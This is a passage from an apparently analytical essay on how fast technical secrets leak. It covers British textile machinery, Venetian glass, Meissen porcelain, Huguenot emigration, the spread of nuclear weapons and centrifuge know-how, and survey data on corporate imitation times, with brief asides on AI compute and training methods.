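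On 2 December 1789 Slater wrote to Moses Brown in Rhode Island to offer his services. Brown, whose own attempts at water-frame spinning had failed, replied that Slater could have all the profits if he made the machines work. Slater had help from David Wilkinson, a machinist, and Sylvanus Brown, a woodworker, and Pawtucket already had some of the region's best ironworkers and mechanics. Even with these skills available, it took a year to turn what Slater remembered into a working mill, which produced its first yarn on 20 December 1790 (Housman, *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*).

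William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, took abroad the ability to build machines, which probably mattered more than any single design. He tried Sweden and Russia before settling in 1798 in Verviers, a wool town then in France and now in Belgium. In 1807 he opened a workshop in Liège that made machines for carding and spinning wool. War and Napoleon's blockade kept British competitors out of the French market, and France gave him citizenship in 1810. His son John opened a much larger factory in 1817, with its own mines and coke ovens, and employed more than 2,000 people by the late 1830s. The Cockerills used their knowledge to build machines that anyone could buy, which helps explain why Gladstone was so worried about Belgian machine makers in 1843.

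France was just as keen to keep secrets once it had them. In 1756 the state signed a contract with John Badger, an English immigrant in Lyon who knew how to give silk a fashionable watered finish. The contract was meant to keep his method in the country.

### How many had left by the 1820s?

Harris traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800, roughly 11 a year. An earlier French thesis by Xavier Linant de Bellefonds estimated 400 technicians and 1,000 workers between 1715 and 1815. The estimates are close given how patchy the records are, but workers who drew no official attention could easily be missing from both.

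The figures for the 1820s are much further apart. In 1824 a witness told a parliamentary committee that 16,000 artisans had gone to France in the previous two years, but admitted that this figure was second-hand. Charles Ross, an MP on the committee, used French police information to estimate that there were 1,300 or 1,400 in France in total. Bensimon thinks Ross was probably close. Witnesses claimed that an ironworks in Charenton, near Paris, had between 500 and 1,200 English workers. Ross said 250, and the true number in 1824 was 248.

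One accurate figure for a large, well-known factory doesn't prove that the police counted everyone, and small workshops would have been easier to miss. The number was also changing quickly, since the same ironworks reportedly had 350 British workers by October 1825. Belgium and the German states had far fewer, perhaps a few hundred. A total of about 2,000 for western Europe in the mid-1820s fits this evidence, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For America, historians have used US marshals' lists of British residents, made during the War of 1812, which are too early to give a figure for the 1820s.

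If Ross was right, France had more British artisans at one point in the 1820s than Harris could trace arriving in the whole eighteenth century, and the ban was still in force. Peace after 1815 and new industries such as machine-made lace drew them there. By then the British government had largely stopped enforcing the ban, and Jeremy dates the last real efforts to about 1807. When unemployed gunmakers in Birmingham wanted to take their tools to America in 1812, the Board of Trade suggested finding them government contracts instead.

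### The repeal of 1824

Joseph Hume asked the Commons for an inquiry on 12 February 1824. He argued that a gentleman could spend his whole fortune in France, while a poor man whose only wealth was his skill could not take it there. William Huskisson, the President of the Board of Trade, agreed with most of this. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* report, he said that the law "had led to nothing else but perjury", and that many British workers in France would have come home when trade was bad if they hadn't believed they were outlaws.

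A parliamentary committee reported in May 1824 that it was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to stop a determined artisan from leaving under any law. It also found, according to Hansard, that workers did not clearly understand the penalties. Many of those abroad wrongly believed they had broken the law by leaving and stayed away for fear of punishment, so the law kept some skilled workers in France. Parliament repealed the ban on 21 June.

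French employers seem to have been better at keeping British workers than Britain was. Witnesses told the committee that contracts, debts and a passport system that employers ran with the police kept immigrants from leaving. But the employers also sent some workers back to England to fetch the newest machines and recruit more people.

### Venetian glass

Venice moved its glass furnaces to the island of Murano in 1291, mainly because of the risk of fire, and forbade its glassmakers to practise their trade abroad. In the mid-fifteenth century they developed cristallo, a glass much clearer than any other in Europe. Glassmakers in Antwerp were producing it by about 1550, roughly a century later, and in 1575 Elizabeth I granted an English monopoly to Giacomo Verzelini, a Venetian who had come to London from Antwerp.

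Some of the know-how leaked from Altare, near Genoa, rather than from Venice. Altare's glassmakers worked in a similar style, and their guild arranged for members to work abroad. Venice could not threaten them because they were not its subjects.

It is unclear how far Venice went in threatening craftsmen who left. Under a much-quoted rule, it would imprison the family of a craftsman who refused to come home and then send someone to kill him, but the rule comes from a set of statutes that many historians consider a forgery.

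The best-known test came in the 1660s, when Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, wanted France to make its own mirrors. The French ambassador in Venice persuaded a small group of Murano mirror makers to leave, and by the end of 1665 they were working for a new royal company in Paris. Venetian diplomats in Paris urged them to return and offered pardons. The mirror makers were reluctant to teach their French colleagues. Early in 1667 two of them died in quick succession, and people suspected poison, but nobody proved it. Most of the others went home that year.

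France still managed to make its own mirrors. The royal company joined forces with a Normandy glassworks that already made good clear glass, and it's unclear how much the Normans learned from the Venetians. In 1672 France was confident enough to ban Venetian mirrors, and by 1684 French ones lined the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles. A few years later French glassmakers learned to cast larger sheets of glass than Murano could make by blowing. Murano makers had first asked for a monopoly on crystal mirrors in 1507, so France caught up about 175 years later.

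### Meissen porcelain

Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony, guarded the recipe for hard white porcelain by locking up the man who knew it. Johann Friedrich Böttger was a young alchemist who had claimed he could make gold. In 1708, while Augustus held him captive, Böttger and his colleagues worked out how to make the porcelain, which Europeans had until then imported from China and Japan. Augustus opened a factory in the castle at Meissen in 1710. Böttger split the recipe between two men, telling one about the clay mixture and the other about the glaze.

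In 1717 Claudius du Paquier, an official in Vienna, recruited Christoph Conrad Hunger, a Meissen gilder who said he had learned the secret of porcelain from Böttger. Hunger couldn't make porcelain, so du Paquier hired Samuel Stöltzel, who had worked with the clay and the kilns. Vienna produced porcelain in 1719. The first worker had therefore left Meissen nine years after Böttger made porcelain in 1708, and Vienna had reproduced it two years later.

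Stöltzel went back to Meissen in 1720, apparently because Vienna hadn't paid him what it promised. Before leaving, he wrecked materials and moulds, and he took with him a talented painter, Johann Gregorius Höroldt, who transformed Meissen's decoration. But the Vienna factory survived, and from about 1750 one of its former workers, Joseph Jakob Ringler, carried the technique to several German factories. Ringler had never worked at Meissen, so its guards had no control over him.

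### The Huguenots

In October 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France and forbade ordinary Protestants, known as Huguenots, to leave. Men caught at the border went to the galleys and women to prison. Historians usually estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 left anyway over the following decades, including many skilled textile workers. The ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia offered the refugees land, tax exemptions and help in setting up businesses, and up to about 20,000 settled there.

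The economist Erik Hornung measured the Huguenots' effect on Prussian industry in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (2014). He matched lists of Huguenot settlers from 1700 with Prussian records from 1802 that gave the value of what textile manufactories used and produced. He could then test whether manufactories in towns with a larger share of Huguenots got more output from the same inputs a century later.

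Towns with a larger share of Huguenots made cloth more productively, but the settlers might have chosen towns that were already good places to make it. War and plague during the Thirty Years' War, which ended in 1648, had emptied some towns much more than others, and the government tended to send refugees where there was room. Hornung therefore used each town's earlier population loss to predict its share of Huguenots, and compared towns using only this predicted share. The effect on productivity remained, and Hornung describes it as substantial.

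This approach works only if the wartime losses had no other lasting effect on textile productivity, which nobody can fully check. Towns that lost half their people may have rebuilt differently or received other kinds of government help. The Huguenots' privileges could also explain the advantage, although skills that the settlers passed on more easily explain why it was still visible in 1802. The study also measures Prussia's gain, not France's loss. The economic historian Warren Scoville argued that the exodus damaged the French economy much less than people had long believed.

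### What kept craftsmen at home?

Porcelain leaked from Meissen in about a tenth of the time that cristallo took to leak from Murano, although very few people at Meissen understood the whole process and Murano had far more glassmakers. A small group is easy to guard, which should make a secret last longer, but rivals also know exactly whom to approach, and by 1717 every court in Europe knew what porcelain was worth.

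Dividing the work delayed the loss of Meissen's secret a little, since du Paquier's first recruit was useless without the second. Manchester machine makers made a similar argument in the 1820s. They thought letting artisans emigrate was no great danger as long as the machines stayed, because building a machine now took several specialised trades. Seventy years earlier, Holker had already overcome this obstacle by recruiting a team. Divided work also needs supervisors, who can learn more than one part of it, and Slater had been an overseer.

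Good pay probably did more than any law to keep skilled workers at home. Holker complained that talented, well-behaved men did not willingly leave their country, and that some French employers dropped immigrants after learning their secrets. Stöltzel's return suggests that broken promises about money could send a man home. But Slater gave up a good position because he thought he could do better, and money couldn't bring back a man who had left for other reasons. Holker said that the British government had offered him a pension of 12,000 livres a year to return, 50% more than his 8,000-livre salary as a French inspector general, but he stayed in France.

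The effect of family and property at home is the hardest to judge. The mirror makers who left Paris in 1667 had a pardon waiting in Venice, and some had good reason to fear staying, so family and property may not be why they went back. Law and Holker both brought workers over with their families, so Britain had no relatives to hold. The Huguenots had far more property at stake than most British artisans, and well over 100,000 of them left despite the threat of losing it.

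## How quickly did nuclear know-how spread?

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The design leaked much faster. A Soviet courier had a detailed description of the bomb weeks before the Americans tested it. Making the fissile material delayed rivals the longest.

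An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting atoms, and the very few materials that work are called fissile. One is uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. A country that wants a bomb must either separate uranium-235 from the rest, a process called enrichment, or make plutonium, another fissile material, in a nuclear reactor.

### Five countries and two kinds of bomb

A thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be many times more powerful. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi give the dates for both kinds in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

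| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | First thermonuclear test | Years from start to atomic test | Years from atomic to thermonuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | about 9 | 3 |

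The date of the first Soviet hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as one. According to Burr's *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, American analysts concluded that the Soviets first tested a two-stage device, the modern type, in late 1955. That would make the Soviet gap six years.

France tested its first bomb 15 years after the Americans, but it had no weapons programme for the first ten of those years. Many people there thought only a superpower could build a bomb. The British test of 1952 undermined that belief, and the French government committed itself to building a bomb two years later. China also had no programme for about ten years. Counting from 1945 therefore greatly exaggerates how long either country needed to acquire the know-how.

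Once they started, all four still took longer than the Americans had. Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort. That is odd if copying is easier than inventing, although few countries could spend as freely. The hydrogen bomb fits that expectation better, since three of the four went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in less time than the United States. Doubts about whether early designs could work had slowed the Americans, and the later countries didn't have those doubts.

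### The forecasts of 1945

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project and knew more about it than anyone else, but his forecasts of how long other countries would need to build a bomb were among the worst. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need three years to develop the science and five years of major effort to solve the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years, and probably 20, if they worked in complete secrecy. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, he wrote in June 1948 that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them "complete blueprints" on the day Japan surrendered.

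Several scientists came closer. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might take six years. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said in 1946 that it would take five, which meant 1951. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel prizewinner at General Electric who had visited the Soviet Union, thought three years might be enough, according to Time's *Science*. But other scientists did no better than Groves. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in an April 1948 letter that he expected the Soviets to be without a bomb "for a long time to come", which he later admitted was a bad guess. Five months later, and less than a year before the Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date.

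Gordin, a historian of science, thinks Groves was right that a shortage of uranium, damaged industry and civilian needs would slow the Soviets more than the physics would. But Groves failed to allow for Stalin's power to force the whole economy to serve the project and to strip factories from occupied Europe. He also seems to have left espionage out of his estimates, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters.

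Gordin also complains that forecasters rarely said which milestone they were predicting. "Five years" could mean the time needed to understand the bomb, run a reactor, test a weapon or build a stockpile. Forecasters who said five years in 1945 often gave the same estimate in 1948.

### What Klaus Fuchs supplied

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist and physicist who had fled to Britain, went to Los Alamos, New Mexico, with the British mission and worked on central parts of the plutonium bomb. In June 1945 he drove to Santa Fe and gave a courier, Harry Gold, a description and a detailed diagram of the weapon. The time to first escape is negative in this case because it is measured from first use, and the bomb had not yet been used.

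Soviet intelligence also got the design from Ted Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos who had volunteered as a source at 19. The second source mattered because a single one might have been an American deception, and the Soviet scientists had reason to fear execution if their first test failed. Other spies supplied information on plutonium and on the American uranium enrichment plants. In all, Soviet intelligence received about 10,000 pages of material from the Manhattan Project.

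In the second half of 1945 the Soviet authorities showed Fuchs's documents to Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues. They were already working on their own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one. Khariton asked for 70 people, and officials questioned the number, but he eventually needed many times more. He later said that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments, and manufacturing gave them more trouble than the physics. In 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy because the scientists knew too little about mass production. The resulting bomb was "very close" to the American one.

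How much time the espionage saved is a matter of judgement. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without the stolen information by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. A summary of the book by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives the saving only as months or even years. Gordin argues in his own book that the Soviets checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time, though the data spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

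Khariton's account supports Gordin, but Khariton had an obvious reason to stress his own team's work. Checking a design is usually quicker than finding one, so Fuchs's information probably saved the Soviets some time. One to three years is a reasonable range, but nobody can do better than an informed guess about what the Soviets would have done without him.

Dean also said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". The Manhattan Project employed far more people, but most of them could not have given away the whole design. In a leak-rate formula for this secret, the number of holders should therefore be much closer to 150 than to the project's total workforce.

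### The Smyth Report

The American government gave away some of the most useful information. Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, a history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The report explained the military importance of splitting atoms and described in general terms the processes that had produced fissile material, but it left out the design of the plutonium bomb.

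Groves approved the release of the Smyth Report because he wanted to protect the details and thought newspapers would soon work out the general picture anyway. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that some people objected at the time that the general picture would show others how to proceed, and that they would discover the details as they worked. The Soviets quickly made a careful Russian translation of the report and used it to train thousands of engineers.

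The critics were probably right. The Americans had pursued several ways of making fissile material in parallel because they didn't know which would work. The Smyth Report disclosed that they had succeeded with both plutonium and uranium-235, so a follower could safely put most of its effort into one. MacKenzie and Spinardi say this confidence considerably helped the Soviets, who concentrated at first on plutonium.

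Even without the Smyth Report, the world would have learned in August 1945 that a bomb was possible. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave top priority to the Soviet project, which had been a modest research effort. The Smyth Report was an authorised release, like the Canadians' announcement of their laser, so it doesn't count as a leak. But Fuchs's diagram was more useful to a government that already knew that a bomb worked and which materials to use.

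### Three physicists and a library

By the 1960s American officials worried that an unknown "Nth country" might build a bomb without stealing anything. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to test this. Its aim, quoted in Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, was to see if "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

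National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has declassified. Livermore picked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team could use the open literature and unclassified help with computing, but had to put every question to the supervising committee in writing so that an expert's facial expression couldn't give them a hint.

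Livermore expected the work to take a year. It took nearly three, although the physicists worked part-time and put in about three person-years in total. They chose a plutonium bomb over a simpler type they could have finished much sooner, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. The physicists "tested" their design hypothetically in April 1967. Dobson didn't hear the result until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima.

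This is good evidence that secrecy about design no longer gave much protection by 1967. But Frank put the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three could have done it. They also recorded some "possible security leaks", both at the laboratory and in print, so their sources may have included some classified information.

Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment didn't show how long a workshop in a small country would have needed to turn the drawings into a reliable weapon. The three physicists also didn't have to obtain plutonium. Livermore estimated that making it would take a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, with another $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff, and called this the major expense of the project.

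### Could the world forget how to make a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which dies with the people who have it unless they pass it on. If everyone stopped designing and making weapons for about two generations, the drawings would survive but much of the skill might not. They call this loss "uninvention", because anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it to some extent.

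Their first piece of evidence is the growth of Los Alamos. The physicists who founded it thought they knew nearly everything they needed. In May 1942 Oppenheimer guessed that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for the laboratory had room for 18 senior scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years after opening, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, most of them working on practical problems that the founders had hardly considered.

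MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers said that their computer programs were only approximations and that experienced people had to judge when to trust them. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. One man tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

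Some of them had already seen judgement get worse. During the three years from 1958 when the United States stopped testing, staff came to trust the programs more, especially after some senior people left. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected certain weapons.

Britain's bomb is the most revealing case. More than 20 people from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Britain therefore had much of the codified knowledge and some of the people, but the bomb still took five years. In 1944 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400, covering both reactors and weapons, but by the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff. The Los Alamos veterans also had gaps in their knowledge. None of them knew,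 for example, how to make a container that could hold molten plutonium without reacting with it.

The British also ended up with a different bomb, but this had little to do with missing skills. The head of the project changed the design in 1950 because he thought it safer for crews to finish assembling the weapon in flight.

Pakistan reportedly got a complete, tested design from China and still needed several years to master it. An American official said that having a "cookbook design" doesn't mean you can bake the cake on the first try.

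MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several objections to their argument. Designers who say their judgement is irreplaceable have an interest in saying so, because many opposed a ban on testing. They also worked on sophisticated weapons, and a crude one might need much less skill. Engineers can learn some of the relevant skills in civilian nuclear power. And nobody is likely to forget that a bomb is possible, which would give any future attempt a head start.

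The record of first tests also counts against their argument. As far as they could tell, every foreign programme's first test worked, even though most of these programmes had no personal contact with an earlier one. At Livermore, where cleared staff could read everything in the Los Alamos files, the first three tests were failures or disappointments, partly because the laboratory deliberately tried new designs. Still, if personal contact were essential, the Soviet Union, France and China should have had at least one first-test failure between them.

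Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often and cost more, but that the lack of it probably won't stop a determined state. This seems the most defensible position. Later work on disarmament also gives tacit knowledge a limited role. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats its erosion as one of several things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

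### Gernot Zippe's memory and A. Q. Khan's papers

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, brought the best simple version out of the Soviet Union in his memory. The Soviets had detained him after the Second World War with other captured Austrian and German specialists and put them to work on enrichment. He returned to the West in 1956, according to a reference entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss technical university.

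In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Gernot Zippe to reproduce his gas centrifuge at the University of Virginia. By 1960 he had done so in a small laboratory, and the machine was far simpler than anything the Americans or Germans were then developing. According to the National Security Archive, the commission then paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to assess how the centrifuge could affect the spread of nuclear weapons, and a team of no more than 15 people mastered it within 15 months.

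Like Samuel Slater, Zippe left a country with a machine's design in his memory and had the machine working within about two years of starting to build. The American government understood the danger immediately. Union Carbide wrote in a study that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret enrichment plant, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

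Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, also took documents. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes how he worked from 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Urenco, the enrichment company that British, Dutch and German partners had founded in 1971. His employers mainly served a civilian industry, and their security was lax. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and lists of the companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan enriched its first uranium in 1978, by Khan's account, and was making weapons-grade material by the early 1980s. It therefore took Pakistan between two and three years to build a working copy and about seven to produce material usable in a bomb.

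The lists of suppliers were probably as useful as the designs. Pakistan had little precision industry, and with the lists it could order many of the components from European companies that already made them. Khan also understood the designs, so he could put the parts together, unlike Joseph Hague, who couldn't assemble his imported spinning mule.

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that the technology spread from Pakistan to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya bought equipment from Khan's network but never built a working enrichment plant. It gave the equipment up, and in 2004 President Bush inspected some of it at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

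### Is a centrifuge within anyone's reach?

The physicist R. Scott Kemp thinks Khan's theft has distracted people from how little a country needs to steal. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly all states could now make a basic 1960s-style machine without foreign help or anything that export controls can stop. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes a passage in which he says fourteen countries had got centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". In his view, access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

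The wartime plant at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By contrast, Kemp estimated that a centrifuge plant big enough for one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, and might cost as little as $20 million in 2014, according to a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

The political scientists Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery question whether building nuclear weapons is so easy. Hymans points out that programmes begun since about 1970 have often taken much longer than earlier ones, or failed, although the technology was older and better known. He mostly blames political leaders who interfered with their scientists and engineers. Montgomery argues that foreign help can even slow a programme down, because it encourages a government to buy equipment that its own people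 don't understand.

The dates MacKenzie and Spinardi collected support the first half of Hymans's claim. The seven countries on their list that began before 1970, including India and Israel, took just under seven years on average to test or acquire a bomb. Iraq began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, computers and electricity, and bought much of the specialised equipment it wanted from Western companies, but by 1991 it had neither a finished design nor enough enriched uranium. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed its most promising source of plutonium, but international inspectors also found that it lacked skilled people.

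Kemp and his critics are partly measuring different things. Kemp asks whether a small team could build a working centrifuge, while Hymans asks whether a government ends up with a bomb, which also requires hundreds or thousands of machines running together and a weapon to put the uranium in. Kemp's sample probably also makes his case look stronger than it is. *Zippe's centrifuges* (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2012) quotes his summary of his earlier research, which described at least 20 countries that "have built or acquired centrifuge technology". A list of countries that succeeded can't show how often others tried and failed. Lists of famous leaks have the same problem because they leave out the secrets that people kept.

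### Secrecy or uranium?

A country can test a bomb only when it has both a design and enough fissile material. If it works on the two at the same time, the slower one sets the date:

T = max(T_design, T_material)

A leak gets a country a bomb sooner only if it speeds up the task that will take longest. Suppose a country works on the design and the plutonium at the same time, and the design would take three years and the plutonium four. Stealing a finished design saves no time, because the country still has to wait for its plutonium.

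The Soviets took four years to break the first American monopoly, mostly because they had to find uranium and build an industry around it. Secrecy about the design can't explain the delay, because they had a detailed drawing of the bomb throughout. By the end of the war Groves had quietly bought control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. The Soviets had to get theirs from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and then from new mines in Central Asia, which they worked with prison labour, according to the New York Review of Books.

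How long design takes by itself is much harder to observe, because nearly every country has had to make its own fissile material. Livermore is an exception, since it could draw on the American stock. It opened in September 1952, chose to try something new, and had its first successful test two and a half years later, in March 1955. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment took about as long to produce a design on paper. If a capable team can design a bomb in roughly three years, the excellent Soviet physicists would probably have had a design ready by 1949 without any help from Fuchs.

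Holloway's estimate of two or three years saved therefore seems puzzling unless the stolen information also helped the Soviets produce fissile material, which it very likely did. The spies passed on data about reactors, plutonium and enrichment plants, and the Soviets learned from the Smyth Report which routes had worked. Knowing what to build first may have saved them more time than the diagram of the bomb did.

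Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had people who had worked on the American bomb, yet it took a year longer to build its own. American secrecy was part of the reason. A US law of 1946 ended the wartime collaboration, and the British had to repeat experiments because the numerical results had stayed at Los Alamos. But Britain also had fewer resources for making fissile material, and other government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff. Perfect American secrecy after 1945 might have delayed the Soviet bomb by one to three years, but Stalin's willingness to spend almost anything on mines, reactors and factories probably sped it up by more than that.

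Controlling materials can delay a rival even after the know-how has leaked, and controlling computing power may do the same for AI. But the American hold on uranium depended on the belief that it was rare, which post-war prospecting soon disproved. The centrifuge then made enrichment much cheaper and easier to hide. Kemp concludes that governments should worry less about keeping technology from states that want a bomb and more about why they want one.

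## How fast do company secrets reach rivals?

The workings of a new product usually reach a rival within about a year, and a competing version tends to follow about two years later. These estimates come from surveys of American firms around 1980. The advantage of surveys over the stories of spinning mules and atomic bombs is that researchers can choose products without regard to whether anyone copied them. Their main weakness is that firms can report only the losses they know about. East German intelligence kept records of many thefts that the victims probably never noticed, and economists have used those records to estimate what stolen technology was worth.

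### When do rivals find out?

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published what he described as the first systematic study of how quickly industrial technology leaks to rivals. He collected data from 100 research-intensive American firms in 13 manufacturing industries. Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Detailed information about how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

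A decision to develop a product or process takes longer to leak than the technical details, but the two periods start at different times. The firm makes the decision at the start of development, when few people know about it. The year for technical details starts once the product or process exists. By then many more people have worked on it, and customers may already have it. If development takes three years, rivals hear about the project before it is half finished and understand the result about a year after it is complete.

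A secret that lasts one year on average has a leak rate, λ, of about 1 per year, roughly 15 times the rate for Britain's four textile machines. But a rival can legally buy a new product and take it apart, which Britain's export ban tried to prevent. Whether this counts as a leak is debatable, since the firm chose to sell the product. American engineers could also change jobs without moving overseas.

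Engineers also pass on know-how without changing jobs. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, described informal networks in which engineers at competing firms trade proprietary information. They meet at conferences and elsewhere, and an engineer with a problem asks a contact who makes similar products or uses similar processes. Von Hippel found that engineers in at least one industry were almost uniformly willing to answer, and thought the same was probably true in many others. Firms gain secrets this way as well as lose them, so managers may have little reason to stop the trading.

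A manufacturing process should be easier to hide than a product, because it can stay inside the factory. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reported that firms were more reluctant to send processes abroad than products, because they thought it was much harder to tell whether a foreign firm was illegally copying a process. In 1974, seven large chemical firms expected to rely on exports to exploit 83 per cent of their entirely new processes abroad in the first five years, presumably by running the process at home and shipping what it made. They expected to rely on exports for only 4 per cent of their entirely new products, and to make most of them in foreign subsidiaries.

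The recipe for training an AI model is also a process, so a developer whose rival suddenly improves will find it just as hard to tell whether the rival copied its methods.

### From knowing to copying

A rival who knows how a product works still needs time and money to make it. Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied both in a 1981 paper, which Mansfield later described in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. They chose 48 new products more or less at random from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them. For the other 14, the researchers relied on detailed estimates from the innovating firm.

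They counted all the costs of bringing the imitation to market, including research, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment and the start of marketing. If the original had a patent, they included the cost of inventing a way around it. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's own research to the day its product went on sale.

On average, imitators spent 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took 70 per cent as long, but the spread was wide. For about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or more than 100 per cent. About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, often because the innovator had more experience with related products and processes, not because the copies were better. That experience gave the innovator know-how that did not appear in its patents and that rivals could not easily get.

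These figures allow a rough estimate of the time from an innovator's launch to a rival's. If the workings leak after a year and the innovator needed T years to develop the product, then

time to a competing product ≈ 1 + 0.7T

For a product that took three years to develop, this gives 3.1 years. Mansfield's data offer a partial check. Competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years of their introduction, which implies a median of three years if the rate was constant. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because I assumed the three years of development and some rivals start work before they have all the details. Still, the agreement suggests that a working copy took about three times as long to appear as the first leak.

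Patents did little to slow imitators. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 per cent. The increase was about 30 per cent for prescription drugs, which are often cheap to copy once a chemist has worked out what is in them, but only about 7 per cent for electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the firm would have had to publish information it was keeping secret.

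### The Pentagon's estimate

Military secrets might last longer than commercial ones, because people who reveal them can go to prison. The Defense Science Board's guess of five years came from its Task Force on Secrecy, which reported in July 1970. Frederick Seitz, who in 1946 had forecast a Soviet atomic bomb within five years, chaired the task force, and its members included Edward Teller, who helped design the American hydrogen bomb.

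The task force was less confident in secrecy than that figure suggests. In its summary, it judged that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years. But it counted independent discovery as well as leaks. For example, it noted that Britain and China developed hydrogen bombs without much delay despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. That is at least as much evidence that capable scientists can work things out for themselves as it is evidence of leaks.

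The task force members thought secrecy was most useful for "detailed drawings and special techniques of manufacture", which they compared to the information companies keep from competitors. They wanted nearly all research and early development to be open. Many Top Secret technical documents were then scheduled to become public after 12 years, and the task force recommended limits of one to five years for most information. It thought the government could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 per cent and guard the rest better.

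The task force also argued that secrecy slows down the country that uses it. It said America's lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research. This is plausible, but the task force did not try to separate the effect of the release from the rapid growth both fields might have had anyway.

John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, had asked the task force how long secrets could be expected to last. In 1974, according to Quist's handbook on the FAS website, he said there could be "no magic formula" for how many years to keep something classified, because it depended on the state of technology, both sides' intelligence work and political events.

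### How quickly does published research spread?

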